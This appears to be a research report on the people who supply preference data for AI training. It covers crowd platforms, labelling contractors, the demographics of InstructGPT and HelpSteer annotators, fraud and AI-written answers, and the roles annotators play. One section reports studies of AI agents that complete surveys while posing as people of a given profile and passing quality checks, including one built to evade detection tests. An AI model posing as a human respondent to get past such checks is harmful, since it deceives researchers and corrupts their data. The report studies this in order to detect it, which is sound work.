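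Honest answers matter for preference data because people may choose the reply they think they ought to like. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports scores on a scale of how far people present themselves in a flattering light. Prolific participants averaged 2.64 and Turk workers 2.74, compared with 3.3 to 3.4 for people from Qualtrics and the mobile survey firm Pollfish. Regular online workers may feel less need to impress researchers, but the scale doesn't measure whether they are also franker when they judge AI answers.

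### Good data from an unusual group

None of these measures of attention or honesty shows whether participants resemble the public, and platforms that do well on one may do badly on the other. The samples that Douglas and colleagues recruited differed widely:

| | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 505 | 496 | 575 |
| Average age | 39 | 42 | 37 | 64 |
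| Women | 36% | 51% | 68% | 67% |
| White | 75% | 79% | 72% | 95% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 82% | 65% | 51% | 42% |
| Chose the Republican Party | 29% | 33% | 19% | 46% |

CloudResearch drew on Mechanical Turk's workforce, yet its sample had far more women and fewer graduates than the Turk sample. Its quality filters may favour different people, or some of the low-quality Turk workers may have given false details about themselves, which would make the Turk column partly inaccurate.

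The TikTok wave could explain why 68% of the Prolific participants were women, but Douglas and colleagues admitted only people who had completed at least 100 surveys, which would have excluded most recent arrivals. Cohen and colleagues sampled 202 Americans on Prolific in April 2021, three months before the video, with quotas for age but not for gender, and 52.5% of them were women.

A single sample is a poor guide to a platform's workers, however. Litman and colleagues write that the share of men in a Mechanical Turk study could range from 25% to 75%, depending on the study's pay, length and advertising. They also report that about 57% of Turk workers were women but women completed only about half the tasks, because men were often more active. CloudResearch had an interest in disputing Peer and colleagues' figures, but this warning also applies to its own samples.

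*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, by Stagnaro and colleagues, compares how well samples totalling 13,053 people represent the public and how carefully participants answer. Samples with demographic quotas were closer to the public, even in some attitudes that the quotas didn't cover, but their participants often answered less carefully. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of the results, participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were careful but less representative, those from the marketplace Lucid were more representative but less careful, and Mechanical Turk did poorly on both measures.

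Stagnaro and colleagues found that two attention checks early in a study improved the answers without making the sample less representative. Stricter selection may make it less so. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting back only the people who gave good data. That suits an experiment that needs attentive participants, but a preference project would need to check whether the second stage excluded some groups.

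### More familiar with AI than other samples

The AIMS survey provides the most direct evidence on whether Prolific participants have unusual experience of AI. In November and December 2024, its researchers gave the same questions to the 1,510 Prolific participants and to 1,099 Americans whom the polling company Ipsos and similar panels had recruited:

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
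| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Owned an AI or robotic device | 43% | 29% |
| Believed that sentient AI already exists | 11% | 17% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

The Prolific group also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions, even after weighting to the census.

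A preference project could try to correct for experience by tripling the weight of each Prolific participant who has none (48 / 16). The AIMS results suggest this might not help much. The researchers estimated how much of each gap in attitudes would disappear if the two groups matched in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI. On moral concern, the averages were 2.94 for Ipsos and 2.51 for Prolific, and these traits explained only 4% of the difference. On perceived threat, matching the groups would have widened the gap from 0.25 to about 0.35 points. People who join Prolific evidently differ from people who join a polling panel in some way the survey didn't measure.

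The AIMS researchers call the Ipsos sample nationally representative, but its members, like Prolific's, chose to join online panels, and quotas made them match the census. The comparison shows that the two groups differ, but it doesn't establish that the Ipsos sample represents the public accurately. Chatbot use has spread since 2024, so the gap in basic experience has probably narrowed. The attitude questions were about AI's moral status and risks, so they don't show whether the two groups would prefer different chatbot answers.

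Preference work may make participants more familiar with AI. Prolific's participants completed more than 380,000 studies and tasks in 2025, some of them evaluations of AI models. The company also tests people for this work and offers those who pass as a separate group, which grew from more than 11,000 in December 2025 to more than 13,000 by April 2026. Developers who recruit from that group get people with proven skill at comparing AI answers, who are likely to be even more used to AI than the rest of the pool.

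## Contractors recruited by data-labelling companies

Customers of a data-labelling company such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Appen or Translated describe the people they need, and the company finds, manages and pays them. This saves the customer a lot of work, but the customer often has to rely on the company for any description of the workers. Researchers on Prolific, by comparison, choose their own filters and can see details about each participant.

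### How the companies choose and assign people

On Mechanical Turk, a requester posted a task and any worker who met its conditions could take it. A labelling company handles more of the steps itself. Wang and colleagues describe how this worked for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and their two suppliers:

1. **Entry requirements.** For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied them for languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coders needed work experience as software engineers, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language.
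2. **Training and trial work.** For the first HelpSteer dataset, candidates took a training course and did preliminary assignments. Only those who passed could join.
3. **Assignment.** Translated matches people with jobs, so they spend less unpaid time searching. It also restricts new sign-ups to limit competition for work.
4. **Review.** Reviewers check finished annotations by hand, alongside automated checks, and the project drops annotators who perform badly.

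When a company assigns the work, regular workers can't take every place before others see the task, as they often could on Mechanical Turk. But the company's choices then determine who contributes, and its customers may know little about those choices.

Much of the published information about working conditions seems to be in the companies' own words. *HelpSteer* (2023), *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues all contain nearly the same paragraph about Scale AI. It lists ethical standards, round-the-clock support and a hotline, and describes pay as depending on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but gives no rates. The paragraph documents Scale's stated policy, but not what annotators earned or how the company handled their complaints.

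Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, hired Surge AI's workers to compare passages from AI-written stories. They could describe the workers only in the firm's words, as "highly skilled and educated native speakers", and they added no filters of their own. They chose Surge because its annotations were better than those from Mechanical Turk. In a preliminary test, Turk workers judged 70–80% of the stories to be human-written, compared with 30% for Surge's workers. Yang and colleagues dropped the question because the result depended so heavily on who answered. Differences in education, attentiveness or pay could each explain the gap.

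Not everyone would call these workers highly skilled. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, class the workers of Scale, Surge and Prolific together as crowdworkers of "variable quality and training". They reserve "domain experts" for people such as doctors, lawyers and linguists.

These workforces are also harder for outsiders to study. On Mechanical Turk, researchers usually survey workers by posting a questionnaire as a task. If a labelling company decides who receives each task, a questionnaire posted this way reaches only the workers the company picks.

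### InstructGPT's 40 contractors

The best-documented contractors worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI has not released the preference data they produced.

Each contractor had a large influence on the model. Together, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 51,000 prompts, or nearly 1,300 prompts per person on average. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the average contractor decided roughly 7,700 to 46,000 comparisons, minus any ties. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison. It kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who did the work full time.

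Nineteen of the 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. Fourteen of them (74%) were under 35 and nobody was 65 or over. Seventeen had a degree, including seven with a master's. Of the 18 who appear to have given their gender, nine were men, eight were women and one chose "nonbinary / other". Because 21 contractors didn't answer, the share under 35 among all 40 could be anywhere from 35% to 88%.

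The survey's best-known figure, that 53% of respondents (ten people) were Southeast Asian, refers to their ethnicity, not where they lived. The nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including India. Filipino was the only Southeast Asian nationality among them. The list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably ticked the nearest one. It would be more accurate to say that about half the respondents came from South or Southeast Asia.

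### What a test of agreement selects for

OpenAI chose the 40 from a larger group of candidates, using four criteria:

- **Sensitive content:** how often candidates and researchers flagged the same text as likely to provoke strong negative feelings.
- **Rankings:** how often candidates ranked answers in the same order as the researchers.
- **Writing:** how well candidates answered delicate prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7.
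- **Range:** which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI used this question because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on each of the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for writing.

A test of agreement measures skill and opinion at the same time. Suppose that half the rankings in a test turn on a clear defect, such as a factual error, and half are a matter of taste. Three invented candidates might score as follows:

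| Candidate | Agreement on defects | Agreement on taste | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' taste | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Less careful, shares the researchers' taste | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Careful, has different taste | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

With a cutoff of 75%, the less careful candidate passes and the careful one with different taste fails. If taste varies with age or culture, the test also unintentionally changes the demographic mix of those who pass. OpenAI's use of other criteria and flexible cutoffs would have reduced this effect.

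The evidence from InstructGPT doesn't show that screening narrowed the range of contractors' views much. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and these people agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened contractors. If screening had left only people with similar views, the screened group should have agreed more, though the two groups may have judged different prompts. Both groups also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But that was an easy choice, with contractors preferring the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, so the similar rates are weak evidence of how the groups would judge a contentious answer.

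Ouyang and colleagues also divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. So the contractors' preferences were similar enough that most of what a model learned from four groups applied to the fifth.

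None of these comparisons includes anyone from outside Upwork and Scale, so they can't show how much the suppliers' own recruitment had already narrowed the range of opinion. They do suggest that OpenAI's test didn't narrow it much further.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer annotators

Anyone can download HelpSteer's preference data, unlike InstructGPT's, but NVIDIA has published less about its annotators than OpenAI did. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The follow-up, HelpSteer2-Preference, added direct comparisons by annotators contracted by Scale AI. Its ethics statement covers their pay and support but not their backgrounds.

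Wang and colleagues give more detail for HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 6,400 annotators took part, so each made only about 20 to 30 of the judgements on the published samples, on average. The paper lists where they were located:

| | General | Science | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Britain | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
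| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | – | 15.4% | – |
| China, Taiwan and Hong Kong | – | – | under 0.05% | 21.4% |
| Samples in the dataset | 18,638 | 4,918 | 8,857 | 8,063 |

The degree requirement for science hardly changed where the annotators came from. The coding group was very different, with more people in India and Egypt combined than in the United States. Scale AI supplied all three groups, so the label "Scale AI annotators" obscures this difference.

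If people within each group did equal amounts of work, annotators in the United States made about 40% of the judgements, and those in five rich, mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) together made about 63%. The dataset therefore relies heavily on these five countries, even though Wang and colleagues count 77 countries and regions. The correct count is at most 75, because the table lists Britain under both GB and UK, and Greece under both GR and EL.

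Annotators also differed in how strongly they expressed their preferences. Scale's annotators mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale may train people to give firmer judgements, or the prompts in other languages may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. The second explanation relies on the prompts' source, since these came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Comparing all the groups casts doubt on both:

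| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Typical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Firm |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Firm |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | Hedged |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Hedged |

The company alone can't explain why some judgements were firm and others hedged, because Scale's annotators gave hedged judgements in HelpSteer2-Preference. The source of the prompts can't explain it either, because prompts from ShareGPT led to firm judgements on code. Scale may have changed its training between the two projects, or answers about code may differ more in quality. Without knowing how Scale trained people for each project, outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the annotators' habits or from the questions.

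### What developers disclose

For *Decoding Alignment*, Ilias Chalkidis examined the published documents for six families of language models from five companies, covering about three years of releases. He put ten questions to each family's documents and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete). One question was how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators:

| Model family | What the documents disclose about annotators |
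|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | InstructGPT's hiring, tests and survey (2022), then nothing further |
| Anthropic's Claude | HH-RLHF's hiring and survey (2022), then only a general mention of data-work platforms |
| Meta's Llama | Llama 2's tests of reading, writing and judgement (2023), with no headcount or demographics, then nothing |
| Google's Gemini | A general statement that some projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity |
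| Google's Gemma | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing |

Figures on who the annotators were exist for only two families, and both date from 2022. As datasets grew, developers disclosed less about their annotators. The early OpenAI and Anthropic projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 pairs by Chalkidis's estimate, while Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without reporting how many people made them. It is also unclear whether the tests Meta describes applied to these annotators, since they may have been only for the staff who wrote example answers.

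Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy but thinks other causes matter more. Developers now write mainly about reasoning and new capabilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely increasingly on AI feedback. He still calls their silence "labor obfuscation", because it hides how much human work contributes to the models.

The audit has some errors. Chalkidis treats InstructGPT's ethnicity figure as showing where annotators lived, and later describes early annotators as predominantly US-based, which fits Anthropic's workers but not OpenAI's. He also counts about 41,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers as their preference data, although they only wrote the prompts and contractors ranked the answers. These mistakes don't affect the main finding, since it is easy to check that a document contains no information about annotators. The overall picture may even be slightly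 too favourable, since Chalkidis left out the French company Mistral because its documents barely discussed the subject.

Sometimes the customer also lacks information about the annotators. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, Appen supplied 25 annotators with an average age of 42, of whom 64% were women, but did not tell the researchers their nationalities or where they lived. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, reports that its annotators, also from a labelling company, were in India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil (8%), Pakistan (8%) and Ethiopia (4%). Neither is a preference dataset, but they show that customers can obtain some of these facts and that what they learn varies by supplier.

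Eckman and colleagues urge researchers to publish their instructions and how they selected labellers. Their slide has a question mark after "demographics". Publishing the selection procedure is easier than publishing demographics because it requires no personal data, and it would show whom a project had excluded from the start.

### Workers' own accounts

All 19 contractors who responded to OpenAI's survey were glad they had done the job, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. They had all passed the tests and joined the project, and they were answering the organisation that paid for their work. Candidates who failed the tests, or contractors who had left, might have answered differently.

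Independent accounts are much less positive. Chalkidis cites several journalists who have reported since 2023 on companies outsourcing this work, mostly to poorer countries. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers describe their experiences in zines, documentaries and podcasts. Eckman and colleagues point to its accounts from a data worker in Latin America, a union of content moderators in Africa and a Syrian student who labels data. They also warn that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage and that some see violent or hateful material without mental health support. Translated, by contrast, claims that its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

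These claims concern different groups and don't necessarily conflict. The Inquiry's participants chose to tell their stories, so it shows what can happen to data workers but not how common their experiences are. Some participants also do other work, such as moderating social media, and personal accounts rarely reveal which dataset someone helped to make.

HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that the journalists' picture applies to only some open preference data. It fits the coding group fairly well, since many of those annotators were in India, Egypt, Bangladesh and the Palestinian territories, but not the general group, where 89% were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

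### From generalists to experts

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip questions that required expertise they lacked. The contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Two to three years later, NVIDIA hired scientists, programmers and fluent speakers of other languages who could judge such prompts directly. They judged 54% of the samples in HelpSteer3-Preference.

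Wang and colleagues argue that harder prompts need this kind of knowledge, and Eckman and colleagues agree that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks. This is a good argument when answers are either right or wrong, because randomly chosen adults would be poor judges of a proof or a database query.

The argument for recruiting experts is weaker for the parts of an answer that depend on taste. NVIDIA's coding annotators also had to assess whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. Professional programmers know those conventions, but a beginner who asked for help might want far more explanation than a professional would. Similarly, a science graduate can check whether an explanation of vaccines is correct, but may be a poor judge of whether someone who left school at 16 would find it clear.

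Hiring experts also excludes most people before any test begins, because few adults have a degree in a particular science. Recruiters sometimes prefer graduates even for work that doesn't seem to need a degree. The company that recruited for *OSWorld-Pro* supplied a "technical" and a "non-technical" group, and generally looked for a bachelor's degree in both. In the non-technical group, 40% had an engineering degree.

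## False identities and answers written by AI

A demographic table describes the person who filled in the profile, but someone else may have done the work. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a language model may also have done some of the work. Most evidence on both problems comes from online surveys, which recruit on the same platforms as many preference projects.

### Hidden locations on Mechanical Turk

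In summer 2018, researchers who used Mechanical Turk noticed a surge of nonsensical answers. Many suspected bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. According to *Threats of Bots and Other Bad Actors to Data Quality*, Dennis and colleagues linked several internet addresses with identical map coordinates to a server farm, a site that rents out remote computers. A worker abroad who connects through a rented American computer appears to be in the United States and can take tasks reserved for Americans.

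A group of political scientists then checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 people who had taken their surveys since 2013. The surveys had all asked for Americans only. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or one that belonged to a rented server. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015. Among the visible foreign addresses, Venezuela was the most common country, followed by India. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) connects the Venezuelan share to an economic collapse that made small payments in dollars attractive.

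A flagged address doesn't prove fraud, because some Americans hide their location for privacy or work while travelling. But in one survey, 24% of respondents on rented servers failed at least one quality check, such as whether their age matched their year of birth, compared with 3% of unflagged respondents. Those on rented servers also gave less coherent political answers, with a correlation between party and ideology of 0.45, compared with 0.86 among unflagged respondents.

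Duplicate accounts are harder to count. In another survey, from August 2018, about 5% of 2,000 responses came from an address that appeared more than once. The true figure could be lower, because some of these respondents were probably housemates, or higher, because people who used a different address for each account would not have been detected. Duplicates also make a pool look broader than it is. If 100 accounts do equal work but one person runs ten of them, the effective number of contributors is 53.

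Most of the suspected bots seem to have been people. Leib Litman of CloudResearch and colleagues showed problematic Turk workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal". The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The team also interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. CloudResearch benefits from the finding because it sells screening, but bots probably could not have taken part in the video interviews.

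Account sales weaken every safeguard based on a worker's record. In a July 2020 survey, at most about 10% of responses from people who reported more than 1,000 completed tasks looked untrustworthy, compared with 35% overall. Anthropic's Masters badge requirement for HH-RLHF therefore probably kept out many dishonest workers, but it would not have stopped someone who had bought an account with the badge.

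By 2020, after Amazon had tightened its rules, the share of responses from suspicious addresses had fallen from about 20% to 10%. But address checks do not catch people who invent other details about themselves, and implausible answers had become more common. The share of respondents who claimed at least two unusual traits or habits, such as having an artificial limb or a gang member in the family, had risen from 6% to 21%.

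### ChatGPT on a summarising task in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many Turk workers were using language models. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and analysed 46 summaries. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries, mostly from an earlier run of the same task, from summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the purpose. On test examples it was right 99% of the time.
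2. They ran it on the new summaries. It labelled 21 of the 46 (46%) as AI-written when it needed to be more than 50% sure, and 15 (33%) when it needed to be 98% sure.
3. They compared the results with a record of workers' typing and pasting. The stricter setting labelled none of the five fully typed summaries as AI-written.

The often-quoted range of 33–46% reflects only the choice of threshold, and sampling error widens it to 20–61%. The typing check is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the five. The accuracy on test examples is better evidence, but those human examples were high-quality summaries from years earlier, and hurried workers in 2023 may have written differently. The task was also tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

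The team repeated the task on Prolific that July, with colleagues from Prolific and Microsoft. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of the 168 participants had used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 people, the rate was 28% when the researchers took no precautions and 16% when they asked people directly not to use a model and made copying difficult.

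Asking people whether they had used AI was unreliable. Other signs, such as impossibly fast answers, made it almost certain that 31 participants had used it, but only 11 of them admitted it. Younger people used models somewhat more, with use about 7 percentage points higher for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old. Removing every suspected AI answer would therefore also make a project's pool of contributors slightly older.

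These figures date from the months when ChatGPT was new. A more recent pilot on Prolific, described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have been doing something harmless, such as moving their own text.

### OpenAssistant's rule against ChatGPT text

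Many of OpenAssistant's volunteers could use ChatGPT while they worked. The project's guidelines barred people who wrote the assistant's replies from pasting unedited text from other sources, and named ChatGPT in bold as one of these sources. Moderators banned users they caught doing this and deleted their contributions. The organisers also searched for phrases that suggested an AI had written the text, such as "as a large language model", and removed the messages that contained them.

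Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could not remove all the ChatGPT text, and that some users may have entered data automatically. They don't say how many messages the searches caught. A phrase search finds only text that mentions being a language model, and most answers about recipes or history don't. It could also catch messages that volunteers wrote themselves, because the guidelines told them to warn users on risky topics that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong.

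The organisers hoped that volunteers' votes would also filter out generic AI text. The Prolific experiment suggests this may not have worked, since summaries classed as AI-written kept more of the essential keywords (40%) than human ones (31%). Volunteers may well have ranked pasted answers highly, and high rankings earned points. In that case the rankings still record human preferences, but ChatGPT wrote some of the top-ranked answers. These undisclosed answers are separate from the messages that OpenAssistant labels as machine-written.

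### AI agents in online surveys

By 2025 the concern had shifted from people pasting in AI-written answers to AI agents that can complete a whole survey themselves. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. It gave coherent answers, kept to an assigned demographic profile and passed nearly all the usual quality checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

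In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's argument combines three problems: a person getting help from a model, a person handing a survey link to an agent, and an agent running its own account on a platform for months without being noticed. Westwood demonstrated the second, but the claim of an existential threat depends largely on the third. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Separating the three problems is still useful, because showing that an agent can pass a survey doesn't establish how many agents are taking surveys.

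One group suggested early on that response-time patterns in its Prolific data indicated bots. It later conceded, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), that a critic had shown these patterns to be insufficient evidence.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, one of two larger audits, compared platforms with funding from Prolific. Its detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of roughly 4,800 from elsewhere, according to Retraction Watch. The researchers suspect the flagged answers came from older kinds of scripts rather than chatbots, because the answers were poor and chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

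The second audit has no such conflict of interest. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% of them failed. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk (reached through CloudResearch) and 9% to 20% on five other platforms. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. People may also have caused some of the failures on the other platforms, since they can paste text or look up answers at home. This and the use of different tests may explain why the rate for Mechanical Turk is so much higher than in Prolific's audit.

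The tests caught nearly every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. An agent built with full knowledge of them was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The researchers take this as evidence that such agents are rare. The argument is weaker for preference work, which can pay more. The agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, so it cost about $17 an hour to run, well below what Meta paid Community Alignment's annotators, although Meta's training and audits would have made fraud harder.

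Platforms have responded with rules and technical checks. Mechanical Turk and Prolific both prohibited AI tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes the live identity checks Prolific added, along with software that looks for AI use during a study. Prolific also offers researchers twice their money back for participants its bot check flags. An identity check when someone joins is good evidence that the account holder exists, but it can't show whether that person completes later tasks themselves.

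### What false answers do to demographic evidence

False profiles distort small groups most. In the August 2018 survey, 5.5% of respondents said they were deaf, more than 14 times the national rate. If respondents were actually deaf at the national rate, about 93% of those answers were false, although some people with milder hearing loss may also have said yes. With that many false answers, a dataset that broke down preferences by disability would attribute to deaf people choices made mostly by people who had clicked "yes" carelessly or as a joke.

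In larger groups, false answers mainly make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the longer of two answers, but one in five accounts in each group belongs to someone who clicks at random. The recorded shares would be 66% and 42%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24. If those accounts instead used a model that picks the longer answer 90% of the time, the shares would be 74% and 50%. The gap would again be 24 points, but both groups would also appear to prefer longer answers more often than they do.

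AI-written text has a similar effect. The Prolific summaries classed as AI-written scored 46% on a measure of how much they resembled one another, while the others scored 27%. If contributors of different ages and backgrounds paste from the same chatbot, their prompts and explanations will look alike, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that background hardly matters.

### Clicking a preference

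Most of this evidence concerns writing tasks, but a preference comparison usually needs only a click. People are less tempted to use a chatbot for comparisons, because pasting two long answers into it takes more effort than picking one, and guessing is easier still. A click also leaves no text for a classifier to examine, so researchers know much less about AI use in this kind of work.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) provide some of the closest evidence. They asked American crowdworkers to compare pairs of online comments and choose one of four options for how a moderator should treat them, to see whether demographic groups judged differently. Turk workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, but only 140 of the first 500 submissions were acceptable. The rest seemed to come from bots or people making no effort, though the 12-minute limit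 may have made some of the work worse, since the task typically took 13 minutes.

The researchers identified human-like submissions by asking participants to explain one answer in writing. Without that question, many of the other 360 submissions could have entered the dataset labelled with a gender, age and political party. An entry test of two multiple-choice questions raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 65%. However, recruitment slowed from 500 submissions in four hours to 203 in about three weeks, and the researchers dropped the test.

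This shows that clicking tasks can attract a great deal of worthless work, but not how much of it involves AI. Random clicks tend to lower agreement between contributors, which a project can notice. People who consult the same model would probably agree with one another unusually often, so a project that keeps the judgements that agree most, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, could favour the model's choices over those of the people it hired.

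## Whether contributors apply instructions or speak for the public

Even if every contributor is a real person who answers carefully, the pool may be mostly young, male or American. That is a problem if contributors are meant to speak for the public, as a jury does, but not if they are there to apply instructions, as a driving examiner does. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators and argues that each needs a different pool.

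### Three roles

Some contributors extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. Designers can therefore overrule or drop anyone who answers differently. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened contractors for agreement with them. An unrepresentative pool is not a fault in this case, and Coyne would expect it to lean towards people who resemble the designers.

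Other contributors give evidence about something the designers want to know. If it is a fact, such as whether a chatbot has the dose of a medicine right, the contributors should know the subject. Finding out what a community thinks, such as whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is itself offensive, calls for a representative sample, as in a poll, although Coyne allows that a few people may be unusually good at judging what others think.

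Contributors' choices can also have authority because of who the contributors are. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a "mini-legislature". It might decide whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact, but refusing to state it is a political choice. Volunteers who found a project through Discord meet neither of Coyne's two conditions for this authority: the group must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer must agree to follow its decisions.

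A project can't combine authority with extension, because dropping people who disagree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because their members are picked at random.

The contributors' role also determines how to treat disagreement. Disagreement usually means that someone is wrong when the question is factual, but on taste or politics it is part of the result, and a project that removes outliers loses some of what it set out to collect. Coyne also warns that when a company presents annotators as independent but controls their answers, the public may blame them for the company's decisions.

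Coyne writes mainly about developers who collect their own data. With open data, the people who collect the comparisons are often not the people who train on them, so a pool of contributors can be adequate for a dataset's original purpose but a poor fit for a later one. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method and considered their workers' common sense sufficient for that. They deliberately left open how a deployed model should behave, but a developer who trains a public chatbot on HH-RLHF uses the same workers' choices to decide it. The developer also cannot claim that the workers were applying its judgement, since they never saw its instructions.

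### Comparing the instructions

OpenAssistant told its volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's guidelines, which put accuracy and helpfulness first, rather than by personal beliefs. The guidelines covered many specific cases. For example, volunteers had to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply but above a wrong one. They had to penalise missing warnings, poor formatting and padding, but not length itself. If a user asked for an opinion, the assistant had to give at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them.

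These instructions fit extension, because volunteers applied the organisers' rules. If rankers are applying rules, most of their differences are mistakes, and voting can help correct them. When three people each apply a rule correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings as votes for a different reason, which is that human preferences vary too much to rely on one person. They also expect the data to reflect the annotators' values. It is unclear whether they wanted the volunteers' opinions, and some volunteers were probably unsure too.

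Anthropic gave its workers more freedom but still set some rules. Bai and colleagues state that workers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but the longer instructions for the helpfulness task told them to use their overall judgement and also not to reward invented facts, to distrust web links, and to expect a polite assistant that refused highly inappropriate requests. Workers didn't always follow these rules and often preferred replies with broken links. Coyne classes the project as evidence because Anthropic chose workers for their thoughtful conversations and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

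The same demographic skew does more damage when contributors use their own taste. With two groups, A and B, the error in an average is:

error = (A's share of the pool − A's share of the population) × (difference between A's and B's answers)

Suppose again that A makes up 90% of the pool but 50% of the population. The first factor is then 0.4 whatever the instructions, but the second can change a great deal. These figures are invented:

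| Instruction and what is counted | Group A | Group B | Pool | Population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer you like better: share picking the longer one | 70% | 40% | 67% | 55% | 12 points |
| Penalise padding: share picking the longer one | 50% | 35% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 6 points |
| Put correct answers above wrong ones: share doing so | 92% | 90% | 91.8% | 91% | 0.8 points |

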